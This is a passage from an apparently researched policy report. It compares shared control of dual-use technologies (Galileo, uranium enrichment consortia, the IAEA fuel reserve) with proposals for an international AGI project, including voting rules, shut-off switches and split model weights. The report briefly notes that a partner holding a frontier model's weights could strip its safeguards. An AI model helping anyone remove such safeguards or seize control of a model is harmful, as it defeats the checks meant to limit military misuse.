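Britain had been part of the Galileo programme from the beginning and estimated its contribution at about £1.2 billion. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British company, built the first experimental Galileo satellite and supplied the navigation payloads for 34 later satellites. British firms had also worked on the encryption and the ground control system.

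Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, and in 2018 the European Commission told British companies that they would be excluded from work on Galileo's secure service. A 2011 law, which Britain had helped to pass as a member, let countries outside the EU negotiate access to the encrypted signal and make some receivers for it, but not manufacture the receivers' security modules. The EU moved a backup security centre from southern England to Spain, and Airbus prepared to move ground control work from Portsmouth to the continent. Britain remained a member of ESA, which buys the satellites on the EU's behalf, but membership gave it no right to the secure work.

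The British government argued that its forces could not rely on a signal whose security Britain could not inspect or help design. The EU replied that it could not share its secrets with a state outside its laws and courts. In late 2018 Britain gave up trying to keep its role and looked into building its own system. It dropped that plan in 2020, when cost estimates ran to several billion pounds.

By the end, Galileo offered different partners quite different things:

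| | EU members | China, 2003–06 | Britain after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial work | All kinds | Mostly applications | No security-related work |
| Use of the encrypted service | Yes | No | Negotiable, but not agreed |
| Making its security modules | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on security decisions | Yes | No | No |

Britain was a nuclear-armed ally of most EU states, and its engineers already knew much of what the rules were now supposed to protect. Leaving the EU still put it in a position closer to China's than to that of Malta or Cyprus, which had contributed far less. Britain's past payments gave it no lasting right to the secure service, because access depended on EU membership. That rule was at least predictable, and Britain had chosen to leave. But a state that joins a consortium as an ally should know what it would keep if its political relationship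 with the other owners changed.

### Why Inmarsat could keep a rival

The most obvious difference between Inmarsat and Galileo is their military value. Inmarsat's telephone service for ships was useful to a navy, but access to it did not make the Soviet Union much more dangerous. Galileo's precise, jam-resistant navigation signal can guide weapons, so each additional government with access to it increases the risk to the others.

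Inmarsat also had less to hide from its owners. The sensitive technology was inside the satellites, and the United States protected it through export licences and by controlling who could approach the hardware. Members could discuss prices, coverage and new services without learning these secrets. Galileo's secrets were part of the service itself and included its encryption, defences against jamming and emergency plans. Owners cannot take full part in running such a service without learning how to attack it. Urenco's owners face a similar difficulty with their uranium centrifuge designs.

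Both superpowers also had their own communications satellites, so losing access to Inmarsat would only have inconvenienced them. This made it easier for them to accept being outvoted, and neither had much to gain by threatening to cut the other off. Europe, by contrast, had no alternative to Galileo except the American navigation system it wanted to stop depending on. Giving China a say in emergencies would have made Europe partly dependent on China instead. China had only a small regional system at the time, but it had the money and engineers to expand it once the partnership proved disappointing. Britain could fall back on the military GPS signal, which the United States provides to its allies and could withdraw.

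Timing, rather than military value, may explain the different outcomes. Inmarsat's first satellites were already flying when the Soviet Union joined, so it was mainly buying a service. China joined Galileo while engineers were still designing it, when a partner could learn much more. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of timing and military value, but they suggest that a rival is easier to admit as an owner of a finished system than as a partner in developing one.

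A shared technology with large military uses is therefore likely to have tiers. The rival may get a share in the civilian service and some contracts, while the leading members keep the military functions and emergency decisions. This can work if the civilian part is worth having and the owners can separate it from the rest. But the rival has very little protection against being excluded from the inner tier, so a rival that needs the military functions will still build its own system, as China did.

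Galileo's engineers could put its two services on different signals with different encryption. A frontier model is harder to divide. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differ mainly in their safeguards. A co-owner who held the weights might be able to remove such safeguards and would then have the military tier as well. A consortium could avoid this by giving the rival only remote access to the model, but the rival would then depend on whoever controlled that access.

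## Uranium enrichment: Eurodif, Urenco and the international fuel bank

Governments argued about how to share uranium enrichment, a civilian technology with military uses, decades before they faced the same question about AI. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily enough to keep a reactor running. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 4 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by removing uranium-238, the other main kind. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the others leaves reactor fuel, and removing another 167 leaves something close to bomb material. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Similarly, an AI model that finds security flaws for a software company has done most of the work an attacker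 would need to do.

Western European states set up two enrichment consortia in the 1970s. France kept control of Eurodif's technology and its partners bought the enriched uranium, while the three governments in Urenco shared the technology. Iran owned part of Eurodif but never received any fuel from it. Iran later enriched its own uranium, using centrifuges based on designs stolen from Urenco's Dutch partner.

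### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

The French senator Genton (1980) wrote in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that Eurodif's founders wanted fuel for their power stations without relying solely on American and Russian suppliers. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the early talks but left to concentrate on a different enrichment technique. France went ahead with Belgium, Italy and Spain, and Eurodif was founded in November 1973.

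Eurodif's plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers again and again because the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. French engineers had mastered this method at a military plant at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley. Italy wanted the new plant and offered larger tax breaks, but the French Atomic Energy Commission owned the process and had the plant built next to Pierrelatte.

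Genton listed what France gained from hosting the plant. French firms won 75 percent of the orders for the 15-billion-franc project, although France held only just over half the shares. France could also keep the design of the barriers secret more easily at home. Finally, it avoided the political risk of having a crucial link in its fuel supply on foreign soil, a risk its partners had to accept.

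Iran joined under agreements made in 1974 and 1975, when the shah was planning a large nuclear power programme. Its atomic energy organisation owned 40 percent of a French-Iranian company, Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect stake was 10 percent. A 1977 US report, quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, and the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) both give the 40 and 25 percent figures. France owned the other 60 percent of Sofidif. Without that holding it would have had only 36.5 percent of Eurodif, so the company through which Iran invested also secured France's majority.

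Owners could take enriched uranium in proportion to their share of the capital. At full capacity the plant could supply about a hundred reactors of 900 megawatts each, so Iran's 10 percent share would have fuelled about ten. Iran had no reactors in operation, though German and French companies had contracts to build four.

Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Many accounts date the loan to 1974, but the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) dates the loan contracts to 23 February 1975, under a cooperation agreement from the previous year. At the exchange rate then, the loan was worth more than a quarter of the plant's eventual cost. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* adds that in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

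### The break of 1979 and the settlement of 1991

The revolution of February 1979 brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power, and at first he had no interest in nuclear energy. The contract for two French reactors ended that April, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, and the French later used the parts in one of their own power stations. In June the new government told Eurodif that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no enriched uranium. Iran had stopped paying several months earlier.

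Iran withdrew a year and a half before its first delivery, which Genton says was due in January 1981. Later accounts often leave out this withdrawal. In 2025, for example, the Stimson Center, an American research institute, wrote that the Europeans "reneged on the agreement" after the revolution, without mentioning that Iran had cancelled first.

Eurodif had built capacity for a customer that no longer wanted it. The company put its losses at more than 9 billion francs over the years to 1990, then about $2 billion, or twice the loan. It started arbitration and asked a Paris commercial court to freeze the money that France owed Iran, which the court did in October 1979. Iran replied that a foreign state's funds are immune from seizure, and a Paris appeal court agreed in 1982. But the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 1984. In 1989 it upheld the freeze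 because the loan had paid for a commercial project and the claim arose from the same project. French courts had thus blocked payment of a debt guaranteed by the French state, for the benefit of a company that France controlled. The 1982 ruling suggests that the judges weren't simply following orders, but Iran could argue its case only under French law.

Italy had also bought more than it needed, because its nuclear programme was running late. It negotiated its holding down from 25 percent to 16.25 percent and stayed in the consortium. Iran's new leaders could perhaps have done something similar, but a revolutionary government that saw little value in nuclear power was unlikely to try.

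The two governments began to settle before the courts had finished. In November 1986 France repaid $330 million, according to an Iranian news agency report in Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). French officials hoped Iran would then help free French hostages held by its allies in Lebanon, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported that month. If so, Iran's bargaining power came from the hostages rather than its shares. In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved arbitration of the rest, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

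The final settlement came in late 1991. Arms Control Today puts the total repayment at $1.6 billion, including interest, and says French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. Iran kept its indirect stake. Parts of the settlement remained secret, so outsiders cannot check either government's description against the full text.

By then Iran wanted the fuel after all and asked for it under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 1991 agreements left Iran with no right to enriched uranium and no access to technology. Sofidif only attended Eurodif's supervisory board and passed on dividends. In 2007 France blocked Iran's share of the dividends to comply with United Nations sanctions. A spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that ran the plant, confirmed in Reuters'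 *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) that Iran had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France. The plant closed in 2012.

### Which account holds up

Iran complains that it lent a billion dollars, owned a tenth of a working plant for decades and got no uranium. France answers that Iran cancelled its orders, left bills unpaid and later accepted a settlement without fuel. France has the better case for the years up to 1990, because Eurodif could hardly deliver uranium to a government that had announced it would not take any, and Iran had no finished reactor to put it in.

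Iran has a stronger complaint about another batch of uranium. In a letter circulated in 2010 by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, Iran described a 1977 contract under which a French company was to convert uranium concentrate into gas. According to the letter, the French government then stopped the company from returning 50 tonnes of the uranium, despite a ruling by a court in Lausanne. This was natural uranium, unrelated to the Eurodif shares, and Iran regarded it as its own property. Iran's envoy to the agency was still asking for it in April 2011, when he said, "How can we trust them?" (Trend, 2011).

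France might well not have delivered enriched uranium even if Iran had kept paying. In the 1980s France was selling warplanes to Iraq for use against Iran, and a French government could easily have found a reason to delay. Iran's shares in Eurodif would not have helped, since the plant, the technology and the courts were all French.

### How Iran used the case

Iranian diplomats later used Eurodif to argue for enriching uranium at home. In *An Unnecessary Crisis*, Zarif (2005), then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, complained that other countries had obstructed Iran's rights as a shareholder in multinational nuclear companies. He argued that relying on imported fuel would leave power stations worth billions of dollars subject to "the political whims of suppliers".

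He also used this history to explain why Iran had kept parts of its programme secret. *Correcting Iran's Nuclear Disinformation* (Goldschmidt and Perkovich, 2007) rejects the picture of Iran as a victim. It points out that Iran had tested centrifuges at an undeclared workshop between 1999 and 2002, and that inspectors had found a document on shaping uranium metal for weapon components. A country that only feared losing its fuel supply would not have needed that document. According to the Stimson Center, the early programme was also motivated by fear that Iraq would get a nuclear weapon during the war of the 1980s. Eurodif gave Iran a grievance that other countries could understand, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the programme.

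The grievance still affected which offers Iran would accept. In 2005 Russia proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian soil, an arrangement much like Eurodif, and Iran would not commit. The environmental group Bellona (2006) reported that in October 2006 an Iranian official, Saidi, suggested instead that France set up a consortium to enrich uranium in Iran. France could have supervised the work through Eurodif and Areva, but nothing came of the idea.

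In 2009 Iran negotiated in Vienna over fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It would send low-enriched uranium abroad for other countries to enrich further and make into fuel. UN sanctions allowed Iran to import fuel for such reactors, as Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009) noted, but Iran wanted France left out because it had failed "to deliver nuclear materials in the past", according to The Hindu. In a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported in Space War's *Medvedev in France backs sanctions on Iran*, Iran called its treatment as a Eurodif shareholder "very strange". The deal collapsed and Iran then made the fuel itself, though factional quarrels in Tehran and Western pressure for sanctions contributed to the collapse at least as much as the dispute over France.

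By 2025 Iran's position had changed little. Its foreign minister, Araghchi, supported a regional enrichment centre but insisted that Iran would also keep enriching at home, according to *Iran rejects US demand to halt uranium enrichment* (The Annapurna Express). Having its own plants did not protect Iran either, as Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three known to be operating in June 2025. Iran then had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026).

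The two countries were at war again in 2026. In May France offered to take Iran's enriched uranium, but President Trump refused (Intelligence Online, *Paris propose d'accueillir l'uranium enrichi iranien, Trump dit non*, 2026). In October Iran's top security official ruled out sending it to any other country, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.gr (*Ιράν*, 2026). A state that enriches its own uranium can't be stopped by another government cancelling a contract, but an enemy may bomb its enrichment plants.

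### Urenco: sharing the technology itself

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been working on the gas centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. In March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop it together, which led to the creation of Urenco. Diffusion still produced 98 percent of the world's enriched uranium in 1980, and Urenco looked small beside Eurodif. But a centrifuge plant uses only a few percent of the electricity that a diffusion plant does, and centrifuges eventually made Eurodif's plant in France obsolete.

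The Treaty of Almelo created a joint committee in which the British, Dutch and German governments each have one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The committee oversees security, safeguards against military use, and any transfer of the technology to outsiders. Urenco handles ordinary business. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest.

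Giving every member a veto can cause delays. In 1978 the Dutch parliament held up a plan to enrich uranium for German-built reactors in Brazil while it debated safeguards. Urenco's first plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, so Germany had none at the time. A German plant opened at Gronau in 1985, and each of the three countries has had a plant since then.

According to Arms Control Today, Urenco's main advantage over Eurodif is equality among the partners. Eurodif's foreign owners could not learn how its enrichment process worked, so they could not easily judge whether to invest in a new one. Urenco's owners could make that judgment, and each would still have a plant and trained staff if the partnership broke up. When Britain left the European Union, it was shut out of secure work on the Galileo satellite system but kept its place in Urenco, which rests on a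 separate treaty.

Sharing the designs also exposed them to theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating secret German centrifuge papers into Dutch. The papers were there only because Germany had shared its work with its partners. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan built an enrichment plant and, in 1998, tested nuclear weapons. Khan also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

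A consortium that shares its secrets is only as secure as its most careless partner. A purely national programme can have a spy in it too, but in Urenco, Britain and Germany had no control over whom a Dutch subcontractor hired, and they suffered the consequences of its carelessness along with everyone else.

### Sealed machines for outsiders

Urenco later found a way to put plants in other countries without giving away its designs. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, calls this a "black-box" operation, in which a country has an enrichment plant on its territory but takes no part in the technical side. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, works this way. The centrifuges arrive as sealed units, and the supplier's specialists install them. The Americans can measure the uranium that goes in and comes out, but they have no right to open the machines and learn how to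 build more.

France accepted similar terms. In 2003 Areva agreed to buy half of the company that makes Urenco's centrifuges, and after the governments signed a further treaty, Areva used the centrifuges in the plant that replaced Eurodif's. Areva could share in the manufacturer's profits but did not receive its secrets. France had placed a similar restriction on its own partners in the 1970s, when it kept them away from the diffusion barriers.

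A sealed plant gives its host more security than a fuel contract does. Centrifuges can run for decades with almost no maintenance, so a supplier that broke off relations could not quickly stop them. The host would struggle to expand or replace the plant, but it would have years to find another supplier. The United States and France could accept these limits easily because both had enriched uranium for their own weapons and could have built an alternative. A country with no enrichment experience would depend on the supplier much more.

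The supplier's risk is that the host seizes the plant and opens the machines. Seals and contracts offer little protection against a government willing to do that. Urenco has put sealed centrifuges only in countries that already had nuclear weapons, where a leak would matter least.

### The fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

Most countries with nuclear power have no enrichment plant and don't want one. They buy fuel on the open market, where several suppliers compete. But they need protection in case a supplier stops selling for political reasons, so the IAEA set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium.

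The reserve is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and holds 90 tonnes. That is enough to fill a large reactor once, or to cover about three years of its normal refuelling. The IAEA owns the uranium, which it bought from French and Kazakh suppliers and received in late 2019.

Donors gave about $150 million for the international fuel bank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the first $50 million, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan provided the site.

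To buy from the fuel bank, an IAEA member must have lost its supply through exceptional circumstances and be unable to get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material, and its board must have no open questions about the country's compliance. The director general decides whether an applicant qualifies, without a board vote on each request. The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power station, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency restock.

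| | Say in decisions | Access to the technology | What remains after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in Eurodif | Indirect, through a company France controlled | None | A claim for money |
| An owner of Urenco | Veto | Full | A working plant and trained staff |
| A host of sealed centrifuges | Depends on the contract | None | A plant it cannot copy |
| A buyer from the fuel reserve | Only its votes as an IAEA member | None | One more chance to buy fuel |

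A share in Eurodif was supposed to provide fuel every year, while the reserve is for emergencies. In theory, Iran's 10 percent share would have supplied ten reactors a year, far more than the whole stock in Kazakhstan could. But users of the reserve pay nothing until they need it, and they don't have to trust a rival's courts. The reserve may also discourage cutoffs without ever selling any uranium, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer that can get fuel elsewhere.

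The agency's board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, but six members abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Many developing countries feared that suppliers would use the reserve to argue that no other country needed to enrich uranium. The rules do not require a buyer to give up enrichment, but a country that turned down both the reserve and a foreign supplier might find it harder to justify having its own enrichment plant.

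The conditions for using the reserve are another reason for distrust. Iran, which has the best-known complaint about a foreign supplier, could not have met them, because the IAEA's board had been examining its compliance for years before the reserve existed. Supporters can reply that donors would never have paid for a reserve open to a country that inspectors suspected of seeking a bomb. Both points are fair. A conditional guarantee protects a country against an unreasonable supplier, but not against a broad group of governments that suspect it of cheating.

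Before a reactor can use the uranium, a factory must also turn the gas into pellets and put them into fuel assemblies made for that type of reactor. Only a few companies make each type of assembly, so a buyer that had quarrelled with its usual manufacturer might own uranium it could not use.

### What carries over to AI

The conditions for drawing on the fuel reserve are public, and an international official applies them. In June 2026, one government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers with a letter that did not set out how they could regain access. States could agree in advance on who may keep using a shared AI model during a dispute, and let an outside body decide whether a user still qualifies. But the IAEA can carry out its decisions because it owns the uranium and keeps it in Kazakhstan. A body deciding on access to a model in an American data centre could only ask the US government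 to comply.

Sealed supply also has a plausible equivalent in AI. A company could install its model in a customer's country on locked hardware that runs the model without revealing the weights. This would work best if the hardware did not need regular permission from abroad to keep running. The lock would also have to withstand a government with plenty of time and money, whereas Urenco has mostly been able to rely on its hosts' good behaviour. The next section covers a proposal to split the weights among several owners.

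Theft would do more damage with AI than with centrifuges. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge drawings, and Pakistan then needed years to turn them into a working plant. Anyone who steals an AI model's weights and has enough compute can run the model almost at once. Urenco's way of sharing knowledge would therefore be more dangerous for AI, particularly if every partner holds a complete copy of the weights.

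Inspection would also be harder for AI. Uranium for a power station and uranium for a bomb differ in enrichment, which inspectors can measure, so the IAEA can sell fuel and later check that nobody has enriched it further. A request to an AI system to find flaws in software may look the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an intruder.

The largest difference between nuclear fuel and AI is that a power company can stockpile fuel. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, and stored uranium remains usable for decades, so a country that loses its supplier has time to negotiate. A model produces each answer on request, so users cannot store answers to next year's questions and can lose service quickly, as Anthropic's customers did within hours.

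The closest AI equivalent to a uranium stockpile would be a copy of a model's weights and the compute to run it. Unlike uranium, the weights would soon be out of date, so the reserve would need new models every few months, and the leading state could stop supplying them.

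## The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar suggested that governments could use Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Their report for Forethought defines AGI as AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. In January 2026 MacAskill published a full design and a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. It defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

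### The case for copying Intelsat

Earlier plans for a joint AI project usually followed the model of CERN or the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce rather than science or war. Intelsat seems a closer match for commercial use because it sold a service and paid its owners a return.

They also argue that a leading state can gain by sharing, because Intelsat gave the United States the global network it wanted and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. They expect sharing AI to bring the United States allied talent and resources, more influence over how AI develops, and greater legitimacy abroad.

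According to Forethought, weighted votes made sharing acceptable to the US government, and interim terms let a small group of allies reach agreement within two years. Forethought argues that if AGI arrives within five years, governments will have little time for a slower process.

This evidence comes mostly from Intelsat's early years, when the United States wanted its partners' goodwill and needed their ground stations. By 1984 its interests had changed and it was licensing Intelsat's competitors. Intelsat therefore shows that a leading state may agree to share a technology, but it doesn't show that the state's willingness to share will last.

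MacAskill and Hadshar concede that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI would have much greater military value, with uses in intelligence, cyberattack, drones and weapons research. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information about military satellites, because American arms export rules restricted sharing it. They answer that a small group of close allies could still share AGI, perhaps with only the founders getting full access to the technology.

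Governments also have less control over AI than they had over satellites. In the 1960s the US government owned the West's only rockets for launching communications satellites, whereas private companies now own nearly all advanced AI chips. A government that wanted to share frontier AI would first have to gain control of it or pay the companies that control it.

America depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, and for them this is the most important difference. ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories cannot replace, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Forethought expects this dependence to win allies better terms, though it may also slow the talks. But it notes that the dependence could end once the United States has its own chip industry, or enough chips. In 1964 the Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected to be stronger in five years. Allies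 negotiating over AI may be at their strongest now, so they have less reason to accept interim terms.

The 2025 report does not claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN. In January 2026, MacAskill went a little further and tentatively called such a project feasible and desirable, but said he had grown more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thought that AI might improve less explosively than he had feared, and that companies might have commercial reasons to make it safe.

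### Members, money and non-members

The proposal has nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill admits that this group is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only one the United States would accept.

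Each founder's equity, or investment share, determines its votes. The table shows what each kind of participant would get.

| | Equity (%) | Votes | Shut-off switch and part of the key to the weights | Right to buy frontier chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15 between them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries that join later | Up to 23 between them | Yes | No | Yes |
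| Companies that invest | Part of the same 23 | No | No | No |
| Countries in good standing | 10 between them | Unclear | No | Only if they join |

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project paid for one such run and the countries in good standing got their 10 percent free, the investors holding the other 90 percent would cover the whole cost. The United States would pay 52/90 of it, or about $578 billion. The eight other founders would pay $167 billion, an average of $21 billion each, and later investors would pay $256 billion.

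The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks a large lead would justify that, because the project could then slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. The end goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

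Members would have to stop building rivals to the project. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission, and inspectors would check that any model it permitted above that limit could not do much to automate AI research. The limit is about fifty times the computing used to train GPT-4, based on the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

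A country outside the project would be in good standing if it could show that it had kept to the same limit and had not attacked members, online or otherwise. In return for giving up frontier models of its own, it would get a share of the profits, access over the internet to some of the project's models (but no control over them), trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that were not in good standing from AI-related trade.

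China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the US government would not accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, although no founder makes chips as advanced as Taiwan's. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in some international bodies.

As a member, China could buy frontier chips, vote its shares and, if it had invested more than 1 percent, sit on the board. But it would have no shut-off switch, no part of the key and no project data centre. It had a similar position in Galileo, where it could join in the civilian work but had no say over security. It would also have to submit its own frontier training to a body that the United States dominated. China already has capable models and armed forces that want them, so it would probably refuse. Losing AI trade would hurt it less than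 it would hurt a country with no AI industry.

### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States would have at least 52 percent of the votes no matter who bought the remaining shares, so it could make any ordinary decision alone and defeat any proposal it disliked. Budgets and the price of access appear to be ordinary decisions, since neither is on the list of major ones. The 1964 agreement required allied support for both.

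The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes:

- which company builds the AI
- the constitution that sets the AI's values and loyalties
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- which applicants to refuse, and which outside countries are in good standing
- how to enforce the treaty, and whether to amend it

The note contains two different rules for major decisions. The rule in its main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a decision. The four chip-supplying countries could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partners could therefore constrain the United States, even though they would average less than 2 percent of the equity each.

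The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill does not explain the difference, which may be an oversight. Under the treaty's rule, the United States might not need anyone else's agreement.

The result depends on who buys the 23 percent set aside for later investors. Companies' shares carry no votes, so each share a company buys reduces the total number of votes and raises the American percentage of them. The figures below assume that the two-thirds rule counts only shares that carry votes, and that countries in good standing can vote their 10 percent.

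| Who has bought the 23 percent | Total votes | American share (%) | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8 | 7.0 |
| Companies only | 77 | 67.5 | None |

If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision and even amend the treaty alone. Companies might well buy most of these shares, since the draft invites those worth more than $1 trillion, most of which are American.

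The same figures would apply on the first day, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages, to pay for successive training runs, and unsold shares cannot vote. The United States would start with 67.5 percent of the vote and keep sole control until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. Once they had bought one point, its 52 percent would be exactly two-thirds of the 78 percent that could vote.

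The United States would keep sole control for longer if countries in good standing could not vote, which the draft suggests by listing influence over decisions as something only members get. The United States would then start with 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6 percent, and would not need an ally until other countries had bought more than 11 points. If the threshold instead applied to all equity, including companies' shares, the United States would always need another 14.7 points. The draft does not make clear which reading is correct.

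Even in the best case for outsiders, in which other countries buy all 23 percent and everyone votes, the nine founders would have 67 votes and the rest of the world 33. That is just over two-thirds, so the founders could outvote everyone else if they all voted together. If even one of the larger partners did not vote with the others, they would need support from outside.

MacAskill could fix the treaty by copying the six-founder condition into it from the main text. He could also adopt the 1964 rule, which required a fixed margin of votes beyond the largest member's own, so that no member could meet it alone, however large its share.

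### Renegotiation after AGI

The draft treaty is temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If it was unclear when AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a good reason for waiting: people will design better institutions once they have had longer to think and have AGI to help them.

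But the smaller founders could lose most of their leverage during the delay. The same note describes how an AGI project might quickly build a superintelligence, automate almost the whole economy and disarm other countries' armies. If that happened in the five years after AGI, the leader would no longer need the partners' chip exports by the time of the conference. Intelsat's members could point to European rockets and satellites under development, but the AGI project's members would have promised not to build a competitor.

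Shares would not shift in the partners' favour in the meantime either. Forethought wants fixed voting weights, because a country with AGI might create vast numbers of digital citizens and claim votes for them. Fixed weights are a sensible precaution against this kind of takeover, but they also rule out a gradual change like the one that cut the American share of Intelsat from 61 to 24 percent without anyone having to argue for it.

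### What a shut-off switch can do

The voting rules work only if the United States obeys them, so the design adds physical safeguards. The project would put half its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with switches that let the leaders of every founding country shut them down. MacAskill mainly worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI.

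An off switch would let a member stop the leader, but it wouldn't give that member access. If Canada lost its service in a dispute, it could turn off the models for everyone else and still have none. A founder whose hospitals and banks ran on the system would hesitate to do that, and the US government would know it. The threat is most believable in an emergency, when a founder would rather nobody had the AI than let one government have it alone.

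The switch would also have to work when needed. Half the machines would be in the United States, where soldiers or engineers could disconnect the switch before anyone abroad knew of a dispute. Designers could make the data centres stop unless they received a regular signal from every founder, but then a fault or a hacker in any of nine countries could halt the whole system. If the switches worked site by site, the United States could use its own to turn off the foreign data centres and keep the American ones running. The switches also couldn't disable a copy of the weights that somebody had already moved to other chips.

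MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States might agree to that because it would lose less. But a partner that destroyed its own chips would leave the American ones running, so it would mostly be disarming itself.

### Whether split weights survive a seizure

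The design also calls for encrypting the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and dividing them so that nobody can unlock them without six of the nine founders. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical method from 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is just a large number *s*, and hide that number in a formula with five other numbers chosen at random:

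f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would get one point on the curve that this formula describes. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, and six are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any six founders could work out *s*. Five founders could draw a curve through their points for every possible value of *s*, and would therefore learn nothing about the key. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the points give no hint of the key's size.)

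The split key would protect a stored copy very well, since the United States and four partners could steal every disk and still be unable to read them. But ordinary chips can only calculate with weights they can read, so a data centre has to decrypt a model before running it. Training also requires readable weights, because it changes them continually, often for months. By the time there was an AGI worth seizing, the founders would already have unlocked it, and whoever took over a working data centre could keep it running or copy the weights from its memory. The split key therefore fails in the situation for which MacAskill wants it, unless the hardware offers further protection.

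Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without putting it back together. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In multi-party computation, each party holds numbers that mean nothing alone, and all of them must take part in each step. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled out both methods for training large neural networks because they needed too much extra computing or communication. It favoured giving each party a different piece of the network, so that the model works only when all of them cooperate. This adds little computing, but founding members on several continents would have to pass data back and forth for every answer. A member that held most of the pieces might also be able to retrain the missing ones.

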